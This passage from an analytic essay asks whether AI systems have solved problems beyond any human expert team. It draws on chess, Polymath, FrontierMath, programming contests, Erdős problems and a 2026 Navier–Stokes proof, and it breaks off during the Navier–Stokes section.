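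The World played far better than most of its members could have played alone, but it lost to Kasparov. On most turns, some of the 50,000 people probably preferred the best move. But a good chess move, unlike the solution to a puzzle, is often hard to recognise, so the best analysts had to persuade thousands of weaker players to vote for it. Kasparov could also read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans. The result is better evidence of how well this way of organising a team works than of what the best possible team could do.

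Mathematics suits large teams better because others can check each step. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem by posting small ideas in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, it concerns noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed fraction of its squares, however small, must complete a line. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991, but only with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments and had essentially found an elementary proof. They published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

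A later Polymath project shows both the strengths and the limits of such teams. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. The project improved many steps of his argument and reduced the figure to 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method that lowered it to 600, and the project combined the two approaches to reach 246. The team improved the argument quickly, but the two largest advances came from people working outside it. Other Polymath projects ended without solving their problems.

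### Teams of mathematicians against o4-mini

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the organization's 2025 competition between human teams and o4-mini-medium, then the best model on FrontierMath. About 40 people at MIT formed eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

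The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. The machine solved five problems, or 22%, which is more than the average team. But 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team, including all five that the machine solved.

Epoch AI put a fair human score for the competition at about 20–30%, between the teams' average of 19% and their combined score of 35%. It grouped 16 of the problems into four advanced subjects, and no team had an expert in all four, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score is too high because it gives the humans eight attempts at each problem and the machine only one.

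The combined score is also much lower than the truth-wins formula would predict if all the problems were equally hard. Eight teams, each with a 19% chance of solving each problem, should together have solved 81% of them. The teams left 15 of the 23 problems unsolved, so more teams of the same kind might not have helped much. More time might have helped, because each team had less than one person-hour per problem. The machine took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and people who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one.

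Nobody appears to have repeated the competition with current models, but they would almost certainly win it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The hardest problems in the team competition came from the tier below. Even a perfect score would not satisfy the expert-team definition, because people wrote the problems and worked out the answers.

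### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a larger test of teamwork. University teams of three share one computer and have five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. The 2025 final in Baku had 139 teams and 12 problems. ICPC (2025) lists St. Petersburg State University as the winner with 11 problems solved, the last of them two minutes before the end. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University each solved 10.

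Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reported that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also solved 10 of the 12 problems under the same time limit. It would have finished second. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the company said it worked under the same conditions as the students (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025).

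No human team solved Problem C, which was to find the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts. Gemini solved it in less than half an hour. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. A standard method finds the best duct settings for any choice of priorities, and Gemini then searched for the priorities that restricted the flow most. A theorem from game theory shows that this solves the original problem.

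Problem C only appears to fit the expert-team definition. A machine solved it and 139 teams did not, but humans had already solved it, because contest judges have to solve a problem before they can set it. The teams had also run out of time, rather than reached the limit of what people can do. In the same contest, Gemini failed on two problems that St. Petersburg solved.

The human teams and the machines had the same time limit, but their conditions were otherwise less equal. Lin and Cheng explain that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, tested them and improved them by looking at all the attempts. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), said that the company used an ensemble of models. The ensemble's first answer was right on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest on the ninth submission. The ICPC organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct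 but did not examine the system that produced them.

The 2026 ICPC final will take place in Dubai in November, so there is no newer result from the same contest. Other contests in 2026 compared machines with individuals. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, while the best human scored 498.27. Two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026).

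The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 came closest to a test against experts, since their 12 human finalists were among the best competitive programmers in the world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up. No human solved Problem C or Problem E, so the finalists' combined correct solutions would have covered only three problems.

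The finalists were competing with each other, though, and a team that shared partial results might have done better. They also had only seven hours. Przemysław Dębiak, who won the 2025 contest in the other division, where entrants improve a solution to an open-ended task, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the machine's score, though he said this was hard to predict (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). If he is right, the machine won by being faster, and its win would not make it smarter than humans under the expert-team definition.

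### Whether a swarm of agents is one solver

Gemini's agents in Baku could be seen as one machine or as a team, and so could the much larger group of roughly 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026.

One argument for treating a swarm as a single solver is that the number of agents depends partly on how engineers arrange the calculation. A single computer can run a thousand agents by giving each a turn, and produce the same messages and the same answer, only later. A human brain also has many parts that work at the same time and pass signals to one another, but nobody calls a person a team for that reason. On this view, it matters only that one system received the problem and returned the solution.

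The opposing argument is that agents in a swarm do much of what colleagues do. Each has its own record of what it has read and tried. They divide up tasks, exchange messages and correct one another, and a swarm may fail because its agents coordinate badly. If a thousand agents solve a problem that one couldn't solve even with a thousand times as long, their success depends partly on how they are organised. It would then be misleading to call the underlying model smarter than humans, just as a hospital's success doesn't show that each of its doctors is exceptional.

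One could test how much the organisation contributes by stopping the agents from communicating while keeping their total computing budget the same. If they solved the problem just as often, the swarm would be no more than repeated sampling, and the truth-wins formula would describe it. If they failed, the agents that could communicate would have been working as a team in the ordinary sense.

Copies of one model make a less varied team than human experts do, since they share the same training and may all miss the same idea. Models from different companies can also be surprisingly alike. In preliminary tests, Epoch AI found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five competition problems as o4-mini-medium, so combining their answers would not have solved any more. Combining the human teams helped a little, since the best team solved six problems and all eight teams together solved eight.

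Under the expert-team definition, a swarm of agents can fairly count as one machine because the human team can also be any size. But a claim based on a swarm's success should cover the whole swarm and the budget it used. Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" describes such a system better than a claim about any single agent does.

### Models that pool experts' work

Even a single model may be a kind of team, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people. In Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that AI models are better understood as a new way to organise human intelligence than as individual minds. He draws on a paper by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model on chess games between players of limited strength and found that it played better than any of them.

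This works much like a majority vote. Suppose each player has a 60% chance of choosing the right move in some position, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 101 such players will choose it about 98% of the time. A model that always picks the move these players would most likely make gets much the same benefit, even if it understands chess no better than they do. But if each player has only a 40% chance of choosing the right move, and those who choose wrongly tend to make the same mistake, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

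A model can gain only so much by imitation. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on stronger players' games did not surpass those players, presumably because they made fewer random mistakes for it to average out. The researchers wrote that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random errors. They did not consider their result evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

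Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four standards a machine might meet. It might make smaller errors than people make on average, than the average of all their answers, or than the best single person. The fourth and hardest standard compares it with the best person on each question. A model that answers questions about water as well as a hydrologist and questions about insects as well as an entomologist could beat both of them on a test of both subjects. But it would only tie with a team of the two, because the hydrologist would answer the water questions and the entomologist the rest.

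A team therefore meets the standard of the best person on each question when truth wins. Cunningham thinks an imitator could surpass that standard in three ways. It might combine different people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could, such as how to translate between two languages that no one person speaks. It might be better at noticing patterns, such as a cycle in astronomers' records that no astronomer has spotted. It might also use tacit knowledge, which people apply in their judgments but can't put into words. He found no clear example of a model that had surpassed the best person on each question.

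A well-organised human team could copy some of these methods. For example, two translators who share a third language can work together to translate between their other two languages. If a machine only combines knowledge that its human sources could have combined themselves, it doesn't meet the expert-team definition, however far it surpasses each of them.

Learning from others can't by itself disqualify a machine, though, since human experts also learn most of what they know from other people. Recent models also do more than imitate. Google trained its ICPC system partly by having it attempt hard programming problems and learn from the results, so it could discover methods no expert had written down. The limits that Zhang and colleagues found for chess don't apply to such a system.

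### Companies and superintelligence

Yudkowsky argues that large companies are not superintelligent, even if a well-organised group can far surpass its members. Companies are not instrumentally efficient, meaning that people can often see better ways to reach a company's goals than the ones it chooses. A commenter in the AI Impacts discussion points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake. Many investors may have recognised the mistake for years, but they had no way to profit by correcting it. If companies were efficient, a well-written contract would be enough to get the best nuclear power plant that people could design, and nobody expects this of a real contractor.

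A reply in the same discussion accepts that companies are far below the upper limit of what a superintelligence could do, and that they are inefficient compared with the best human institutions, such as markets. But efficiency is relative, so a company may be efficient compared with a small group trying to restrain it, even if traders in a market can see its mistakes. History may therefore contain useful examples of people trying to control an institution more capable than they were.

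Under the expert-team definition, a company can't be smarter than every possible human team, even if it is much smarter than any person who works there. Its staff are a human team, so if they solve a problem without help from a smarter machine, a human team has solved it.

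## How to tell that a problem is beyond human experts

To pass under the expert-team definition, a machine must solve a problem that people are unable to solve, but historical records can only show that people haven't solved it. A problem with no known human solution may be beyond human experts, but there are more ordinary explanations. Hardly anyone may have tried to solve it, or somebody may have published the answer in a paper that everyone forgot. The problem may need tools that nobody has developed yet, or experts may have been a year from solving it when the machine did.

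Here, a problem is beyond human experts if they couldn't solve it by working on the subject, even over decades or centuries. The definition has to exclude blind search, which would eventually solve any solvable problem with a checkable answer.

### "Open" problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed well over a thousand problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Companies and hobbyists have tried AI models on hundreds of them, and the results are the best available evidence on why problems stay open.

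In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake.

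The confusion came from the word "open", which on Bloom's site meant that he knew of no solution. Sawhney and Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that, in practice, the label meant at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. At the end of that October, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems had this label, which gave almost no information about how hard anyone had tried to solve them.

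Several Erdős problems that were thought to be open had already been solved. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397 was a question from the 2012 contest that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved problem 1089, although the remark's author hadn't known it.

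In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems labeled "open". Of the 13 problems the search settled, it solved four and found forgotten human solutions to the other nine.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated the October episode as a bad sign for OpenAI's hopes of building superintelligence. A careless announcement is weak evidence for that conclusion. Finding a solution that specialists had overlooked is useful, even though it can't satisfy the expert-team definition.

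### Problems that few people had tried

Barreto and his friend Liam Price had more success in January 2026 with problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody found the same result in the literature, but people found similar results with similar proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes the problem as open but minor. A few good mathematicians working on it for a month would probably have solved it too.

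Tao attributes such successes to AI models being "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he calls this work tedious and thankless, and says people don't want to do it. If he is right, many of these problems stayed open because solving them wasn't worth an expert's time. Bloom's site supports this, because a list and a little attention were enough to settle many problems there before most of the AI attempts. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", in some cases because someone had rediscovered an old proof.

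Tao also keeps a public record of AI's contributions to each Erdős problem. By early 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. They mostly helped by searching the literature, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original, valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

Counting a machine's successes doesn't give its success rate, and Tao warns of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Mathematicians also seldom publish their failed attempts, so if no paper mentions a problem, many people may have tried and failed to solve it, or nobody may have tried.

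### A famous problem from 1946

Neglect can't explain why experts failed to solve the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe it as a famous problem on which mathematicians had written numerous papers. The problem is to place a given number of dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. With four dots, the best arrangement is two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of dots, no arrangement does much better than a regular grid.

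On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* explains that the model found less symmetrical patterns with many more pairs. Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath projects, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

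Good mathematicians failed to solve the problem for eighty years, but it may still have been within their reach. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they had more reason to look for a proof than for a counterexample. The model's construction used algebraic number theory, a well-established field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Perhaps no expert in that field had spent long enough looking for a counterexample.

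The follow-up work is also evidence that the problem was not out of reach. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved on the model's result. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. They had seen the model's answer, so this doesn't show that they would have found it themselves. But it is hard to believe that people who could extend the idea within a month could never have come up with it.

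Sometimes experts can't solve a problem because nobody has developed the tools they need. Fermat's Last Theorem stayed unproved for more than 350 years, and Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s relied on mathematics developed only in the twentieth century. A machine that proved the theorem in 1900 would have seemed to surpass every possible human team, but people proved it less than a hundred years later.

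### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Announcements like OpenAI's leave out most of the information needed to judge them. Tao made this complaint in a July 2026 lecture, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). In Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, he objected that companies announce successes but not failures and often don't disclose their costs. It is also unclear how much people guided the models and how much of each solution was already in the literature.

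Bloom had criticised the use of his whole list of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, since the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much work people have put into them. For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, he chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

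Each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no human help or internet access. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

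Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

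Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers can't be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction that people had found brought it down to about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any percentage above zero, there is a set whose largest member is below that percentage of 2^n.

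Astra's argument uses linear algebra, which every mathematician learns. Bloom has since rewritten the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. So people might have been able to find the answer at any time in the last few decades. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need some time to recognise this.

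The benchmark also shows that a solver's failure proves little. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all of Astra's attempts, including 172 failures on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved. Yet by October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 problems, which were the hardest on Bloom's list, had been solved within about two months, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had tried and failed to solve twelve of these. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on October 6, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts at 722 papers on 372 open problems. Anyone who had concluded in September that machines couldn't solve those twelve would have been wrong by the end of October, and conclusions about what people can't solve rest on similar evidence.

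### Problems that people had solved in secret

The First Proof project avoided the uncertainty about human ability by using problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten such problems from their own research and gave everyone a week to solve them with AI. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that she and a coauthor had needed more than a week to solve hers. She told the Harvard Gazette that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap".

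Even here, a partial proof of one problem was already online, in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the 2014 Fields medallist who posed it. People also sent the organisers many claimed solutions. The mathematician Daniel Litt looked at many of those in circulation and found most of them bogus, though he thought a few might be right.

For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and at least two experts read each one. They gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. This is good evidence that machines can do the kind of work mathematicians do between one paper and the next. But people had already solved every problem, as in the programming contests.

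### When experts were already close

A machine may also solve a problem that experts had already partly solved. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

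If the group is right, Claude's contribution was smaller than the announcement suggested, since it started from people's unpublished results. The problem was also probably not beyond experts, because some of them had been making progress on it. That progress would count as evidence even if Claude had never seen the group's findings. Whether the problem meets the expert-team definition depends on what the Copenhagen researchers would have found in a fifth or a fiftieth year, and deciding who deserves the credit wouldn't settle that. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

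### Finding an answer and checking it

A hard problem is useful as a test only if someone can tell whether the machine has solved it. This is easiest when checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. For example, one can find the prime factors of 9,797 by dividing it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until a division leaves no remainder. This takes 25 divisions, because the smallest factor, 97, is the 25th prime number, whereas checking the answer takes one multiplication, 97 times 101.

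The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors grows quickly as the numbers get longer. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number known as RSA-250. Even with a method much better than trial division, this took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Each of the two factors has 125 digits, so checking them by multiplying on paper takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which a careful person could do in a day or two.

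In *Mathematical definition of "intelligence"*, Smith (2006) builds an entire intelligence test on this gap. The test consists of two programs:

- The problem generator uses random numbers to produce an endless series of problems. With each problem it also produces some secret data, which the solver never sees.
- The solution checker reads the problem, the secret data and the solver's answer, and gives a score.

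For instance, the generator could pick two large primes at random, keep them secret and publish their product. The checker would give one point for the correct factors. The solver can submit any number of answers, but only the last one before it requests the next problem counts. Smith compares solvers by their total scores after the same amount of time. One solver is more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test and better on some.

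Smith insists on answers that a program can check quickly, because otherwise nobody could justify the scores to a sceptic. He argues that such questions can still cover nearly everything one might want from a great mind. "Find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis less than 200 pages long" qualifies if the proof must be written in a form that a program can check. A solver that could answer all such questions would be a better mathematician than any person.

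The factoring example also shows that someone can know an answer without being able to find it. Whoever runs the generator can look up the two primes in the secret data, but only because the generator started with them. The same person might be unable to factor another number of the same length. So a problem can still be beyond human experts even if someone knows the answer. The programming contest problems were not, because the judges had solved them without starting from the answers.

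Smith's test would not fix the expert-team definition, though. His main theorem describes a fairly short program that eventually scores about as well as any competing program on every test. Like Levin's search, it tries out all possible programs, and a team could follow it on paper. Smith compares performance in the long run, and there the team would do about as well as any machine.

### Open problems as test questions

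Smith's generator can make unlimited new problems, but nobody needs the answers. Open research problems are more valuable, and for some of them people can write a program that checks solutions before anyone has found one. Epoch AI says that every problem in its collection *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has such a program, called a verifier. A typical solution is an object such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. Most open problems in mathematics don't fit this format because they need a proof of a general statement. Verifiers are also hard to write, and in July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. The object a problem asks for may also not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems can't be solved by any person or machine for this reason.

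Lean can check general proofs, which is why FrontierMath Erdős uses it. But writing a proof in Lean may be a huge job. The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model may therefore find the solution to a problem but still fail because it can't write the proof in Lean.

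A proof can also pass a proof checker but prove the wrong statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the others depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third.

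Outside mathematics, usually no program can check an answer. UQ, a benchmark that Fan Nie and colleagues published in 2025, consists of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites on subjects from computer science to history. Language models first screen the proposed answers for errors and contradictions, and human experts then examine those that pass. The best model at the time passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and experts confirmed that some of these answers were correct.

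UQ is useful for testing whether models can answer questions that real people have asked, but it is much weaker evidence of human limits than the Erdős problems. UQ selected questions that had attracted readers and votes, but those who voted for a question may have spent little or no time trying to answer it, and someone who knows the answer may never have visited the site.

### Forecasts, strategies and policies

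People would most like a superhuman machine's help with decisions, such as how to prevent a war or which industries to invest in, but the expert-team definition is poorly suited to such decisions.

Forecasting problems don't fit a definition that gives the expert team unlimited time, because the team could wait for the event and read the result in the news. Requiring an answer before the event would set a deadline, which the definition can't include.

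Checking forecasts is difficult too. If a machine gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been excellent or poor. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events the machine gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Even a good record may be luck. If a million people each predict 20 yes-or-no events by tossing a coin, at least one will probably get them all right, although each person's chance of doing so is about one in a million.

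There are also events that no one can predict. Smith gives an extreme example, in which the solver guesses one coin toss in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and scores a point for each round in which every guess is right. The chances of scoring are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so no solver can expect more than one point in total, even if the test never ends. Before we can blame experts for failing to predict a revolution, we need to know how much of the outcome was as unpredictable as a coin toss.

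In strategy, the result also depends on an opponent. A general may win because his plan was brilliant or because the other side blundered, and nobody can fight the battle again with the experts' plan. The same is true of company takeovers. Games such as chess avoid this problem because they can be played repeatedly under the same conditions.

People may not agree on what counts as a solution to a policy problem. Suppose a machine recommends an interest rate, the central bank adopts it, and inflation falls to 2% while unemployment rises by a percentage point. Some economists will call this a success and others a failure. Even those who agree on the goal can't rerun the year with the rate a human committee would have chosen. Governments can test some policies in randomly chosen towns, but they can't test a whole country's monetary policy that way. A machine could be far better than people at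 making policy without ever producing a solution that clearly meets the definition.

### What would count as evidence

For problems with checkable answers, a long history of failure is some evidence that experts can't succeed. How much depends on how hard they tried, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let q be the probability, before anyone has tried, that a problem is beyond experts. Let s be the probability that experts would have solved it by now if it were within their reach. After they have failed, Bayes' rule gives

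**probability that it is beyond experts = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × (1 − s))**

Suppose q, the probability that a problem is beyond human experts before we consider their failed attempts, is 10%. Let s be the probability that those attempts would have solved the problem if experts could solve it. If hundreds of specialists have worked on it for a century, s might be 90%, and their failure raises the probability that the problem is beyond experts to about 53%. If only two people ever looked at it, s might be 10%, and the probability rises only to about 11%. Nobody knows the right value of q, but the calculation shows why a problem's age is weak evidence without a record of the work people have done on it.

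Such records are rare. One exists for a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, which became the first of Epoch AI's open problems that AI solved. Human Progress reports that Brian and Larson couldn't prove it when they wrote the paper or in several later attempts. This record is better than an "open" label alone, but it covers only two people's failures on a problem that Brian himself rated only "moderately interesting", so s can't have been very high.

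A prize is indirect evidence that people have worked on a problem. Erdős offered anything from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending on how important or difficult he considered a problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tao compares these seven to lighthouses because they draw so many researchers. A large prize suggests that many people have tried to solve a problem, but it doesn't show how many or for how long. The amount also reflects what the donor believed at the time. Bloom left some problems with large prizes off his list of 68 and included many that had no prize.

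A direct experiment would be more convincing. First Proof hid human solutions from machines, and one could do the reverse. A company whose machine had solved a famous problem could announce that a solution exists, keep it sealed, and pay several teams of the best specialists to work on the problem for five or ten years. If any team succeeded, the machine would have failed the definition's test. If all of them failed, s would be high and well documented. Knowing that the problem could be solved would give the teams an advantage over earlier researchers, so their failure would be stronger evidence. The company would have to wait up to a decade for recognition, and everyone else would have to wait as long for the solution, so such an experiment may never happen for any problem that matters.

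Even if every expert team so far has failed to solve a problem, a later team might succeed. Ruling that out requires a proof. Computer scientists have proved that certain tasks require a minimum number of steps, called a lower bound. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver has to move every disc except the largest out of the way, then move the largest disc, then move the rest back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore at least doubles the number of moves. However skilled the solver, a stack of 64 discs takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

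Few problems have a strong proven lower bound on the number of steps needed to solve them. Much of the world's encryption depends on factoring large numbers being hard, but nobody has proved that it is, and a mathematician might still find a fast method. A lower bound on steps also applies to machines. A computer making a billion moves a second would take 585 years to solve the 64-disc Tower of Hanoi, and it would make the same moves as people, only faster. The expert-team definition requires a bound that applies to human experts but not to the machine, and proving one would first require a mathematical description of every idea an expert could ever have.

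## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 as a test

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The result had advantages over most earlier machine results as a candidate for meeting the expert-team definition. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for about 90 years, a large prize had drawn attention to it since 2000, and a computer could check the proof. OpenAI also published enough about the run to compare it with human labour.

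### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air. In units that make the fluid's viscosity equal to 1, they are

**∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0**

The symbols have the following meanings:

- u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, and ∂u/∂t is how fast it changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the effect of the fluid carrying its own motion along with it.
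- Δu is the effect of viscosity, or internal friction, which evens out differences in speed between neighbouring points.
- ∇p is the effect of differences in pressure.
- f is any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller.
- ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed.

The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blow-up. The fluid's motion can concentrate energy in smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads it out. If a swirl becomes half as wide and twice as fast, the terms for these two effects both grow eightfold, so neither is automatically stronger. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the motion stays smooth for at least a short time, and that a rougher kind of solution exists for all time. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always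 work* explains that he couldn't show that the smooth kind lasts.

If an outside force is allowed, it is easy to produce a singularity by choosing any velocity that becomes infinite, putting it into the equations and calculating the force that would cause it. In general, that force becomes infinite too. But the prize problem requires a smooth force, meaning one that can be differentiated any number of times, even at the moment of the blow-up. The terms on the two sides of the equations must therefore become enormous and almost exactly cancel.

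The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. Statements A and B say that without an outside force, a smooth start always leads to smooth motion, either in infinite space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in every direction (B). Statements C and D say that in the same two settings, some smooth start and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C could both be true, since a fluid might break down when pushed but never when left alone.

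OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of both C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes it form a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex's core shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

Many experts had understood the problem to be about a fluid with no outside force. Scientific American reported that the problem was solved as written, but not as those experts imagined it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the use of a force a "controversial loophole". The expert-team definition lets P be any problem, so P can be statement C. But if P is whether an unforced fluid can break down, OpenAI's agents did not solve it in September.

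### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

OpenAI began training the model behind the proof on August 28 and has not released it. On September 1, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they gave the model all six that were still open, along with some easier problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

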